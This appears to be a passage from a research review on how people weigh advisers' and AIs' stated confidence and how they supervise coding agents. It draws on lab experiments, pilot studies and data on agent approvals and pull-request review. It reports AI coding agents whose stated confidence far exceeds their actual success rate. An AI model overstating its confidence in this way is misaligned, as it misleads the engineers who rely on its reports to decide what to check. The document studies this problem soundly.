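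The adviser's confidence, however, made no significant difference to how much weight people gave the advice. They gave accurate advisers more weight than inaccurate ones, 0.84 against 0.54. The 0.54 is hard to interpret, because the researchers measured how far people moved but not in which direction, so someone who moved away from bad advice would also have counted as influenced by it.

The second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, varied access to feedback on the adviser's accuracy. Some participants got it free after every photograph, some never got it, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

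| Feedback on accuracy | Weight on a confident adviser | Weight on an unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| One lottery ticket each time | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The adviser's confidence made a significant difference when people had to give up a ticket to get feedback and when no feedback was available, but not when feedback was free. Without feedback, people followed a confident adviser almost completely, whether the advice was right or wrong.

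Participants who could buy feedback bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five when their adviser was unconfident and 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. Those who never bought feedback gave confident advisers about twice as much weight as unconfident ones (0.83 against 0.42). Buyers gave the two nearly identical weights (0.67 and 0.68). Participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

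The effect on checking may matter more to a Delegator than the effect on trust. Checking less often after a confident report is reasonable if confidence predicts success. But in this experiment, confidence was unrelated to accuracy, and it still discouraged people from buying the information they could have used to find that out.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 people to separate the effect of an adviser's confident manner from the effect of claiming certainty. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice. In some studies they chose between two advisers instead.

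People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. As an exception, Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that people disliked it when advisers who seemed confident qualified their advice with "probably".

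Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested advice that came with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. In all but one of their studies, people were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when the advice included an interval, although the difference was not always significant.

This is consistent with the preference for overconfident stock advisers, because both advisers gave probabilities and the students favoured the one whose probabilities were more extreme. An agent may therefore lose little credibility by stating a 60% chance of success instead of promising it, but still lose work to another agent that states 95%.

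### Trust without feedback

Delegators often get no feedback on work they accept without checking. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) examined how people choose whom to trust without feedback. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, said which held more, and rated their confidence. They then heard a recorded adviser's opinion and could revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that first answers were right about 70% of the time. About half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback on individual answers.

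Without feedback, a person can still compare the advice with their own answer. If the person is right with probability *a*, the adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If the person is right 70% of the time (*a* = 0.7), they will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 62% of answers, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54%. Agreement therefore points to the better adviser, although agreement rates understate how accurate both are. The method works better when the person also considers their own confidence, because disagreement is stronger evidence against an adviser when the person was sure of the answer.

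In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Even without feedback, participants gave more weight to accurate advisers and to those who were always right when they sounded sure.

The second experiment, with another 46 people, removed the independence. Two of its four advisers show the problem. About seven in ten of a participant's first answers were right.

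| | Right answers the adviser agreed with | Wrong answers the adviser agreed with | Adviser's accuracy | Chance the participant was right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but often disagreed | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 80% | 92% |
| Inaccurate but often agreed | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 60% | 69% |

Agreement from the accurate adviser was strong evidence that the participant was right, while agreement from the inaccurate one slightly lowered the chance that the participant was right, from 70% to 69%. Without feedback, however, participants' trust ratings depended on how often an adviser agreed with them, and accuracy had no detectable effect. Accuracy had some influence on how far they revised their answers, but agreement had more. With feedback, trust depended mainly on accuracy, though people still favoured advisers who agreed with them.

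In the third experiment, with 50 people, the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but differed in when they agreed. Participants without feedback trusted an adviser who tended to agree when they were already confident more than one whose agreement didn't depend on how confident they were. Participants with feedback put the least trust in the adviser who tended to agree when they were confident, and the most in one who tended to agree when they were unsure, which is when support is most useful.

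An engineer who never sees test results may judge an agent in the same way. If she and the agent respond to the same clues, such as a clear error message, each agreement would increase her trust without giving her good evidence that the agent is accurate.

### Misuse, disuse and appropriate trust

Automation researchers have studied similar errors in how people rely on machines. In 1997, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is not using it when it would help. AI researchers more often use the terms over-reliance, for accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance, for rejecting it when it is right.

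John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that designers should aim for appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do, rather than maximum trust. An overall success rate is not enough for this. For example, an aid that is right 95% of the time in clear conditions and 50% of the time in poor ones is right 80% of the time overall if two-thirds of cases are clear. Someone who always assumes 80% will trust it too little in clear conditions and too much in poor ones. A confidence report that was accurate for each case could correct both errors.

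### Pilots and an icing aid

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or tail, and the two call for nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* tested two kinds of icing aid with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the problem, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. Accurate information from either display improved performance. Inaccurate information made performance worse than having no aid, especially when it came from a command display. An agent's advice to ship a patch resembles a command display, while a description of what it tested is closer to a status display.

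In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether seeing an aid's confidence change would help people decide when to doubt it. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to detect icing. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other fifteen saw its confidence update continually on a display that, according to a presentation by Taylor, showed the current level and how it had changed over time.

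Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The groups were small, but the participants were experts doing a realistic task, unlike the students in most adviser experiments. The comparison is also useful for delegation because it compares confidence about the case at hand with a base rate.

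### Alarms that state a likelihood

A conventional alarm is either on or off. When faults are rare, most warnings from even a good alarm are false. Suppose a machine develops a fault in 1% of hours, and its alarm sounds in 95% of the hours with a fault and 5% of those without. Only 16% of the alarms are genuine, so operators may learn to ignore them. A likelihood alarm instead shows how probable a fault is, so operators can act on strong warnings and take a closer look after weak ones.

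Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), tested this idea with a target detector. Forty-one students saw each simulated radar image for one second. The aid then stated 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that the image contained a target, and the students decided whether it did. The aid was calibrated, so targets were present in 25%, 50% and 75% of those images, respectively. With good-quality images, the students responded as follows.

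| Aid's confidence | Images students said had a target | Empty images students said had a target |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34% | 26% |
| 50% | 52% | 40% |
| 75% | 77% | 63% |

The students' answers followed the aid's confidence closely. Spain and Bliss consider this useful but warn that false alarms also rose with the aid's confidence, from 26% to 63% of empty images. They compare this to automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's cue instead of thinking for themselves.

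However, sensible use of the aid would also produce some extra false alarms, because it makes sense to call a doubtful image a target when a target is more likely. The total number of errors is a better test, and it suggests that the students used the aid too little. Calculated from the averages, their accuracy was about 70% both on images that the aid rated at 75% and on those it rated at 25%. They would have scored about 75% by always answering "target" for the first group, despite a false alarm on every empty image, and "no target" for the second.

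Spain and Bliss also told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, although it performed identically. With good images, the description made no significant difference. With poor ones, students told it was advanced reported a target in 85% of the images the aid rated at 75%, while the others did so in 74%. At a rating of 50%, the figures were 66% and 53%. When people can't see the evidence clearly, a system's reputation can change how much weight they give the same stated confidence.

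### From single answers to long tasks

The finding most likely to apply to agents is that people rely on stated confidence when they have no results to go on. This reliance depends mainly on the delegator's situation, and much delegated work resembles the experiments where feedback was missing or cost something. People may respond differently to confidence from an AI than from a person, but that needs to be tested in experiments with AI.

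The penalty for exposed overconfidence is less certain to apply to delegated work, because those experiments revealed mistakes almost at once. Suppose an agent always states 90% confidence but succeeds on 35% of tasks. If the engineer sees each result immediately, she has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first two tasks. Two failures are 42 times as likely from this agent as from one that succeeds 90% of the time, so she should quickly become suspicious. If she delegates ten tasks a week and failures take three weeks to surface, she will have accepted 30 patches, about 20 of them faulty, before she learns of the first failure. By then she may not remember what the agent said about that patch.

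Egocentric discounting may also protect an engineer less when she delegates a fix. The judge in an adviser experiment has already produced an answer and weighs bad advice against it. The engineer usually hasn't written a fix herself, so she has nothing to compare with the agent's patch. At most, she has a rough estimate of whether the agent would succeed.

A changing confidence level, like the one in the icing study, helps only if it tends to fall when the system is wrong. Coding agents' mid-run confidence mostly failed to do this in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, so displaying it may not help an engineer as it helped the pilots. The engineer also lacks the pilots' second source of evidence, an aircraft that responds within moments if the diagnosis is wrong.

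Judging an adviser's reliability from one mistake is also riskier with agents than with people. A witness who is confidently wrong about the morning may well be overconfident about the accident, since the same memory and habits produce both reports. An agent's bias can change with the task or the version, so an engineer who has learned to trust its reports on short fixes still knows little about its reports on long ones.

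## Do people notice when an AI's confidence is wrong, and do they adjust?

People tend to mostly believe an AI's stated confidence, and without feedback few notice when it is ten points too high or too low. If they see each result immediately and the confidence is informative, most learn to correct for the error within a few dozen cases. Warning them about the error works less well, because they may then reject good advice as well as bad.

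### Accurate confidence without better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment on how people respond to well-calibrated confidence. In it, 72 people predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own prediction and a statistical model's. Half of them saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar cases. Separately, half had to choose without seeing the model's answer, which made the choice more like delegation. Everyone learned the correct answer after each case.

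Participants who saw the model's confidence chose its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. This held whether or not they could see the model's answer. Some participants knew that the model lacked a useful fact they could see, the person's marital status, but this made no significant difference to how much they relied on the model.

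Joint accuracy did not improve. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. The model was more accurate than they were even when its confidence was lowest. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so low confidence was a poor reason to take over. High confidence was a good reason to follow the model, but people mostly agreed with it already in those cases. Agent C's reports in the earlier example had the same weakness, since none of them changed which choice was best. The experiment also had only nine people in each combination of conditions, so it could have missed a small improvement.

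### Ten points too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) deliberately made an AI's stated confidence wrong for some participants. In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People were right about 65% of the time unaided, and the AI was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest. Participants did ten practice tasks, judged whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and then did 30 more tasks. They received no feedback on any of the tasks.

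Of the 84 people whose AI was miscalibrated, 23 identified the error, compared with about 28 if they had all picked one of the three answers at random. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right.

They had little chance of doing better. Over ten practice tasks, the overconfident AI gave seven right answers where its confidence implied eight. A calibrated AI that stated 80% confidence would also get seven or fewer right about a third of the time. Even someone who saw every result would need about 110 results to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident by much more than ten percentage points, so anyone who saw their results could notice it more easily.

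In a second experiment, the researchers gave another 126 people more help during practice. They told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate, showed them whether each of their answers was right, and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end. Participants again received no feedback during the 30 main tasks.

| Help during practice | AI's average confidence | Identified the error | Switched to wrong advice | Did not switch to right advice | Gain in accuracy |
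|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 29% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| None | 70% | – | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| None | 80% | 26% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| Told and given feedback | 60% | 76% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| Told and given feedback | 70% | – | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| Told and given feedback | 80% | 74% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

(The figures for not switching to right advice seem to include tasks where the participant already agreed with the AI, so the differences between rows mean more than the levels.)

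Without help, people relied too much on the overconfident AI and too little on the underconfident one. In both cases, their accuracy improved by roughly two-fifths less than it did with a calibrated AI, although the AI's answers were equally good in all three groups.

With help, about three-quarters of participants identified the error, but their decisions hardly improved. Those with the overconfident AI switched to wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and their gain in accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people without help. Those with the underconfident AI did not rely on it more, although they had reason to.

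Participants had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence. Average trust in the overconfident AI's answers was 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, even though the AI was equally accurate and participants had seen its accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers as they judge other people, so an overconfident AI seems arrogant and an underconfident one seems unskilled.

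The warning may also have misled people about the size of the error. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who took 20 points off an average confidence of 80% would have put the AI's accuracy at 60%, below the 65% that people managed alone, and would have had good reason to reject much of its advice. This can't explain the group with the underconfident AI, though, because their example also had a gap of 20 points, which should have made them rely on the AI more. So a general loss of trust seems to be at least part of the explanation. Everyone who got help received both the warning and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

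### Confidence that gives away the answer

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a much larger effect of calibration. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After a first attempt, participants saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone had solved about 26% of them.

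Advice with "calibrated" confidence raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with "miscalibrated" confidence raised it by 2. The researchers used these words in an unusual way, calling a case calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (eight puzzles), and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence (seven puzzles). The AI's confidence was medium on the other five puzzles.

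On the eight matched puzzles, anyone who accepted high-confidence advice and ignored the rest would have made the right choice every time. No realistic agent can label its advice this reliably. If an agent states 80% confidence on 100 tasks and succeeds on 80, it is calibrated in the ordinary sense, but this classification would count its 20 failures as miscalibrated.

All participants saw the same AI, so they never compared a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one. Its high and low confidence labels were accurate on eight puzzles and misleading on seven, and the researchers sorted the puzzles into these groups afterwards. The difference between 20 points and 2 therefore shows how strongly people followed the labels. Converting the published odds into percentages makes this clearer.

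| First answer | AI's advice | AI's confidence | Final answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Low | 12% |
| Right | Wrong | High | 32% |
| Wrong | Right | High | 35% |
| Wrong | Right | Low | 86% |

Low confidence did the most damage, because it led people who were wrong to ignore correct advice. High confidence in wrong advice affected overall accuracy less, because most people already had these puzzles wrong. It could do more harm on work that people usually get right.

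Participants rated matched advice slightly more useful than mismatched advice, at 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch without knowing about it. The confidence label affected ratings much more. Advice labeled high confidence averaged 2.48 and advice labeled low confidence averaged 1.87, which fits the older finding that people prefer confident advisers. Matched and mismatched advice came with different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the results.

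### When a less accurate AI helps more

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) examined discrimination, which they call metacognitive sensitivity, separately from accuracy. They asked how much an AI's advice helps someone who can also answer the question alone.

Suppose the person is right with probability *h* on every question, the AI is right with probability *θ*, and their errors are independent. If the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly, the person would accept the right answers and deal with the rest herself. Her accuracy would be

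*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*h*

If the AI's confidence were uninformative, her best option would be to rely on whichever was more accurate, herself or the AI. If she is right 55% of the time (*h* = 55%), an AI that is also right 55% of the time, but whose confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, would raise her accuracy to 80%. An AI that is right 66% of the time, but whose confidence doesn't separate them at all, would raise it only to 66%.

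Between these extremes, she should accept the AI's answer whenever its confidence makes it more likely to be right than she is. Her accuracy is then

*h*[*θ*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *θ*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *θ*[1 − Φ(*r*)]

where *r* = (logit(*h*) − logit(*θ*))/*d* − *d*/2. Here *d* is the distance between the AI's average confidence on right and wrong answers, measured in log-odds and divided by their common standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first part of the formula covers the questions she answers herself, and the second covers the right answers she accepts from the AI. AUROC equals Φ(*d*/√2).

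To test the theory, Li and Steyvers showed 110 people moving dots in four colours for three seconds and asked which colour was most common. Participants answered, saw the answer and confidence of one of five simulated AIs, and could then revise their own answer. They learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials. Their average accuracy before the advice was 55%, so the table compares their results with what the formula gives for *h* = 55%.

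| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | Accuracy from the formula | Participants' accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

Participants did significantly better with the AI in the last row than with the first three, even though it was right less often than any of them. They also came close to the formula's results, so they must have used its confidence well.

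This reversal depends on the person being able to do something useful when the AI is unsure. If *h* is close to zero, the expression for perfect discrimination shrinks to *θ*, and the most accurate AI is always the best. A manager who can't program gains nothing from knowing which patches will probably fail unless she can have them tested or pass the work to someone else. At the other extreme, the engineer in the login example can always write the fix herself, so better discrimination saves her effort instead of raising her accuracy.

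People's errors also need to be fairly independent of the model's. In the income experiment, people did worst on the cases where the model had low confidence, so passing those cases to them did not help. If the patches an agent has low confidence in are also the ones engineers find hardest to write, its stated confidence will be less useful than the formula suggests.

### Learning from results

In that dot-counting experiment, the confidence was worth following. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) later tested whether people can learn to correct for biased confidence. They told 200 people that an AI was judging which colour of dot was most common, and asked them whether each of its answers was right. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence. Participants were told immediately whether each judgement was correct, and they made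 50 judgements in about nine minutes.

The overconfident AI's stated confidence was typically about 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so the best rule was to accept only answers with a stated confidence above 75%. Participants judged correctly in 55% of the first ten trials and 87% of the last ten. They accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at the start and 19% by the end. Correct judgements also rose from 62% to 88% with an underconfident AI, and from 62% to 86% with one that was neither overconfident nor underconfident.

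Li and Steyvers describe this learning with the same logistic formula that analysts use to recalibrate confidence. The intercept represents a person's general trust in the AI, and the slope represents how much the AI's stated confidence affects the person's belief that it is right. At the start, the average intercept was 0.60 and the average slope was 0.69, which turns a stated confidence of 90% into a belief of 89%. After each result, the person updates both values using the error, which is the difference between their belief and the outcome. The intercept changes by the error times a learning rate, and the slope changes by the error times a learning rate times the log-odds of the stated confidence.

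Suppose both learning rates are 0.1 and the AI is wrong after stating 90%. The error is −0.89, so the intercept falls to 0.51 and the slope to 0.49. The person now reads a report of 90% as 83%. The slope falls by more because 90% is far from 50%. The fitted model gave people separate learning rates for the intercept and slope, and for right and wrong answers, and it matched 75% of their individual judgements.

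Learning was much harder for a fourth group, whose AI was more confident when it was wrong. Their share of correct judgements rose from 42% to 69% on average, but 44% of them never learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, those who failed to learn had a slope of almost exactly zero, meaning they had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was right but hadn't learned that it suggested the AI was wrong.

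People seem to need immediate results to learn which AIs to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models discuss reasoning questions with people by live text chat. Some models always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept the reliable models' answers 67% of the time and the unreliable models' answers 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unreliable models persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the reliable ones did no better, at 38%. Reliance was high from the first conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

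Jones and colleagues varied the models' accuracy, not their stated confidence, so their study doesn't directly measure how people adjust for wrong confidence. But people who couldn't see results failed to notice even a model that was wrong every time, so people in that position are unlikely to notice a modest bias in stated confidence.

### Effects on people's own confidence

A delegator compares the agent's chance of success with her own, and the agent's confidence can affect her estimates of both. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make the same kind of income predictions as in the 2020 experiment. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI whose confidence averaged 80%, then another 40 alone, and stated their confidence each time.

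People's confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's confidence while they worked with it, and some of the change remained after they stopped. This happened whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched. People who learned the correct answer after each prediction shifted less, and no significant change remained after they stopped working with the AI.

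Participants' accuracy did not change with their confidence. It averaged 64% on the tasks they answered without AI help, compared with the AI's 80%. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving their confidence closer to the AI's made their calibration worse. In the first stage, more confident people tended to be slightly more accurate, but this correlation disappeared in the second stage and did not return.

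The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice may explain some of the change. The AI's average confidence was also always high. A less confident AI might lower people's confidence, which would improve the calibration of anyone who started out overconfident.

Confidence in one's own ability affects delegation directly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people were each given ten grammar-checking tasks, ten travel-planning tasks and ten questions about pictures. For each task, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let an AI answer, without seeing the AI's answer first. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each task, participants saw the correct answer, then estimated the AI's chance of being right next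 time and rated their confidence in themselves.

Belief in the AI raised delegation, and self-confidence lowered it. In the model that included both, a ten-point increase in belief multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.21, and a ten-point increase in self-confidence multiplied them by about 0.86. For someone who would otherwise delegate half the time, the first change would raise the rate to about 55% and the second would lower it to about 46%.

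People's beliefs also moved in the right direction after each result, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies they should. For example, someone might expect the AI to be right 70% of the time, and hold that belief as firmly as if it came from ten past tasks. If the AI then gets three of the next ten tasks right, she should lower her estimate to 50%. If she adjusted half as far, she would still be at about 60%.

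People's beliefs about the AI also carried over between tasks. A belief ten points higher at the end of one kind of task predicted a starting belief about three points higher for the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as an error because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since skill at one kind of work can be evidence of skill at another. But an agent's success on easy work may make people slow to recognise its failures on hard work.

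The AI in this experiment did not state its confidence. Together with the income study, the results suggest that a confident report could increase people's belief in the agent, which makes them delegate more, but also raise their confidence in themselves, which makes them delegate less. Neither experiment measured the combined effect.

### Weak signals and slow results

The most encouraging result is that people can learn to correct a biased AI in 50 trials, but this depended on the AI's confidence being very informative. Someone who used it perfectly could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. For the coding agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues, the highest AUROC for estimates of finished work was 0.58. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, and with equal numbers of successes and failures, someone who used such estimates perfectly would judge correctly only about 56%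 of the time.

An engineer could therefore learn that an agent is overconfident much sooner than she could learn whether its higher estimates mean a higher chance of success. If an agent averages 73% confidence and succeeds on 35% of tasks, a few dozen known results would make the overconfidence obvious. But 100 tasks were not enough to establish whether GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded more often when it was more confident. She might reasonably use a correction with a slope near zero, treating every report from that agent alike.

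She would also learn more slowly than people in a laboratory. If she delegates ten tasks a week, 50 results take at least five weeks to collect, and a new version of the agent may arrive before she has them all. Faulty code often crashes or fails a test, which gives her some quick evidence, but a legal brief or a market analysis may look equally good whether or not it is correct.

The laboratory tasks also differ from delegated work in other ways. Most took seconds, and participants' mistakes had little or no consequence for them. Participants usually produced their own answer first, as in the adviser experiments. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues is closer to delegation because participants chose before seeing any answer, but its tasks were also short and it included no confidence reports. Higher stakes might make people more careful, while longer tasks would make it harder for them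 to judge the work themselves.

Professional experience may not keep people from relying too much on a confident AI. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, with an AI that classified breast ultrasound images. High confidence scores increased their trust but led to over-reliance and less accurate diagnoses. The study was small, and because it did not vary how well calibrated the scores were, it can't show whether clinicians would notice miscalibration.

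Participants in most of these experiments could only accept or reject the AI's answer, whereas the engineer can also test a patch before shipping it. The clinicians could spend longer on an image, and they did so when the AI's confidence was low. If engineers do the same, they will spend less time checking faulty patches when the agent is overconfident about them.

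## How do people who use agents at work decide when to check them?

There is little direct evidence on whether engineers check less when an agent reports high confidence. Companies and researchers have published large records of how often people approve, interrupt and review agents' work, but these records don't include the agent's stated confidence. They show how closely people supervise agents in general and suggest some reasons why.

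### Approvals and interruptions

Some of the most detailed records of how people check agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it asks for permission before each action, such as running a command or changing a file. Users can instead approve all actions in advance and interrupt if something looks wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as people gain experience, they use full automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops) among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but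 by watching the work and stepping in when needed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, a rate that even careful users could reach if nearly all the requests were harmless.

The interruption rate is a poor measure of checking, though. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Longer turns also leave more time to interrupt, so the rate per turn could rise even if users don't watch more closely.

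Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Many of its stops had little to do with doubt. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. To test whether the questions track real risk, researchers would need to compare how often the work succeeds when the agent asks and when it doesn't.

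### Why experienced users approve more

The rise in automatic approval could come from people learning to trust agents. It could also come from the default setting, because everyone starts with manual approval and some people may change it as soon as they find out how.

Experienced users may also have been less inclined to supervise an agent from the start than people who try it a few times and leave. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had used the agent heavily, averaging about five sessions a day.

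Developers differ in how much freedom they give agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers to rate the autonomy they allowed agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and average differences between activities accounted for 2.1%. The remaining 70% includes cases where one developer trusts an agent with testing and another trusts it with planning, so the kind of work may explain more than 2.1% of the variation.

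Harder tasks could also explain some of the change, because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If complex tasks fail more often, people are supervising least where failure is most likely. (A model estimated these figures from records of the actions, and it tended to overstate human involvement.)

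Following the same people over time removes some of these differences. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the time in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. The changes did not get smaller over time. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) still found the effect of experience after adjusting for the size of each change.

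Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results better than learned trust, because they would expect reviewers with well-founded trust to keep inspecting the code as closely as before. That expectation is doubtful, because a sensible reviewer would check less as an agent improved. In the login example, a check stops being worthwhile once the chance of success passes 80%. Better code would also leave less to comment on. Yu and colleagues would need a direct measure of the code's quality to separate the two explanations, and they didn't have one.

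The survey showed some signs of inattention. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands, without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. This was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but most of the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

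How much freedom people give agents may depend partly on their own skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a model rated each user's expertise in the task. A novice's prompt typically led the agent to take about five actions, and an expert's about 12. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. If experts' delegated work succeeds more often, they have good reason to let the agent do more between checks.

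However, the ratings may exaggerate the effect of skill. They depended partly on what users asked the agent to verify, and success counted as verified only if there was evidence such as passing tests. Asking for tests could therefore raise both a user's rating and their chance of verified success. The study also had no data on whether the code worked after the session.

Expertise also affects what people do when something goes wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Checking an agent's work is less useful to people who can't fix the problems they find.

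### How often people review agents' code

Pull requests leave a public record of review, but studies of that record disagree widely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents and found no recorded review of any kind on 61% of them. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) separated pull requests that people submitted with AI help from those that automated accounts submitted. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed changes over time.

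| Study | Pull requests involving AI | Share with no visible human review | Share for human-written ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | All from agents | 84% | – |
| Duma and colleagues | From agents, in projects with both kinds | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged, submitted by people using AI | 79.0% | 19.8% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged, submitted by automated accounts | 1.7% | 19.8% |
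| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, mid-2025 | Over 50% | About 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, early 2026 | Falling towards 14% | About 14% |

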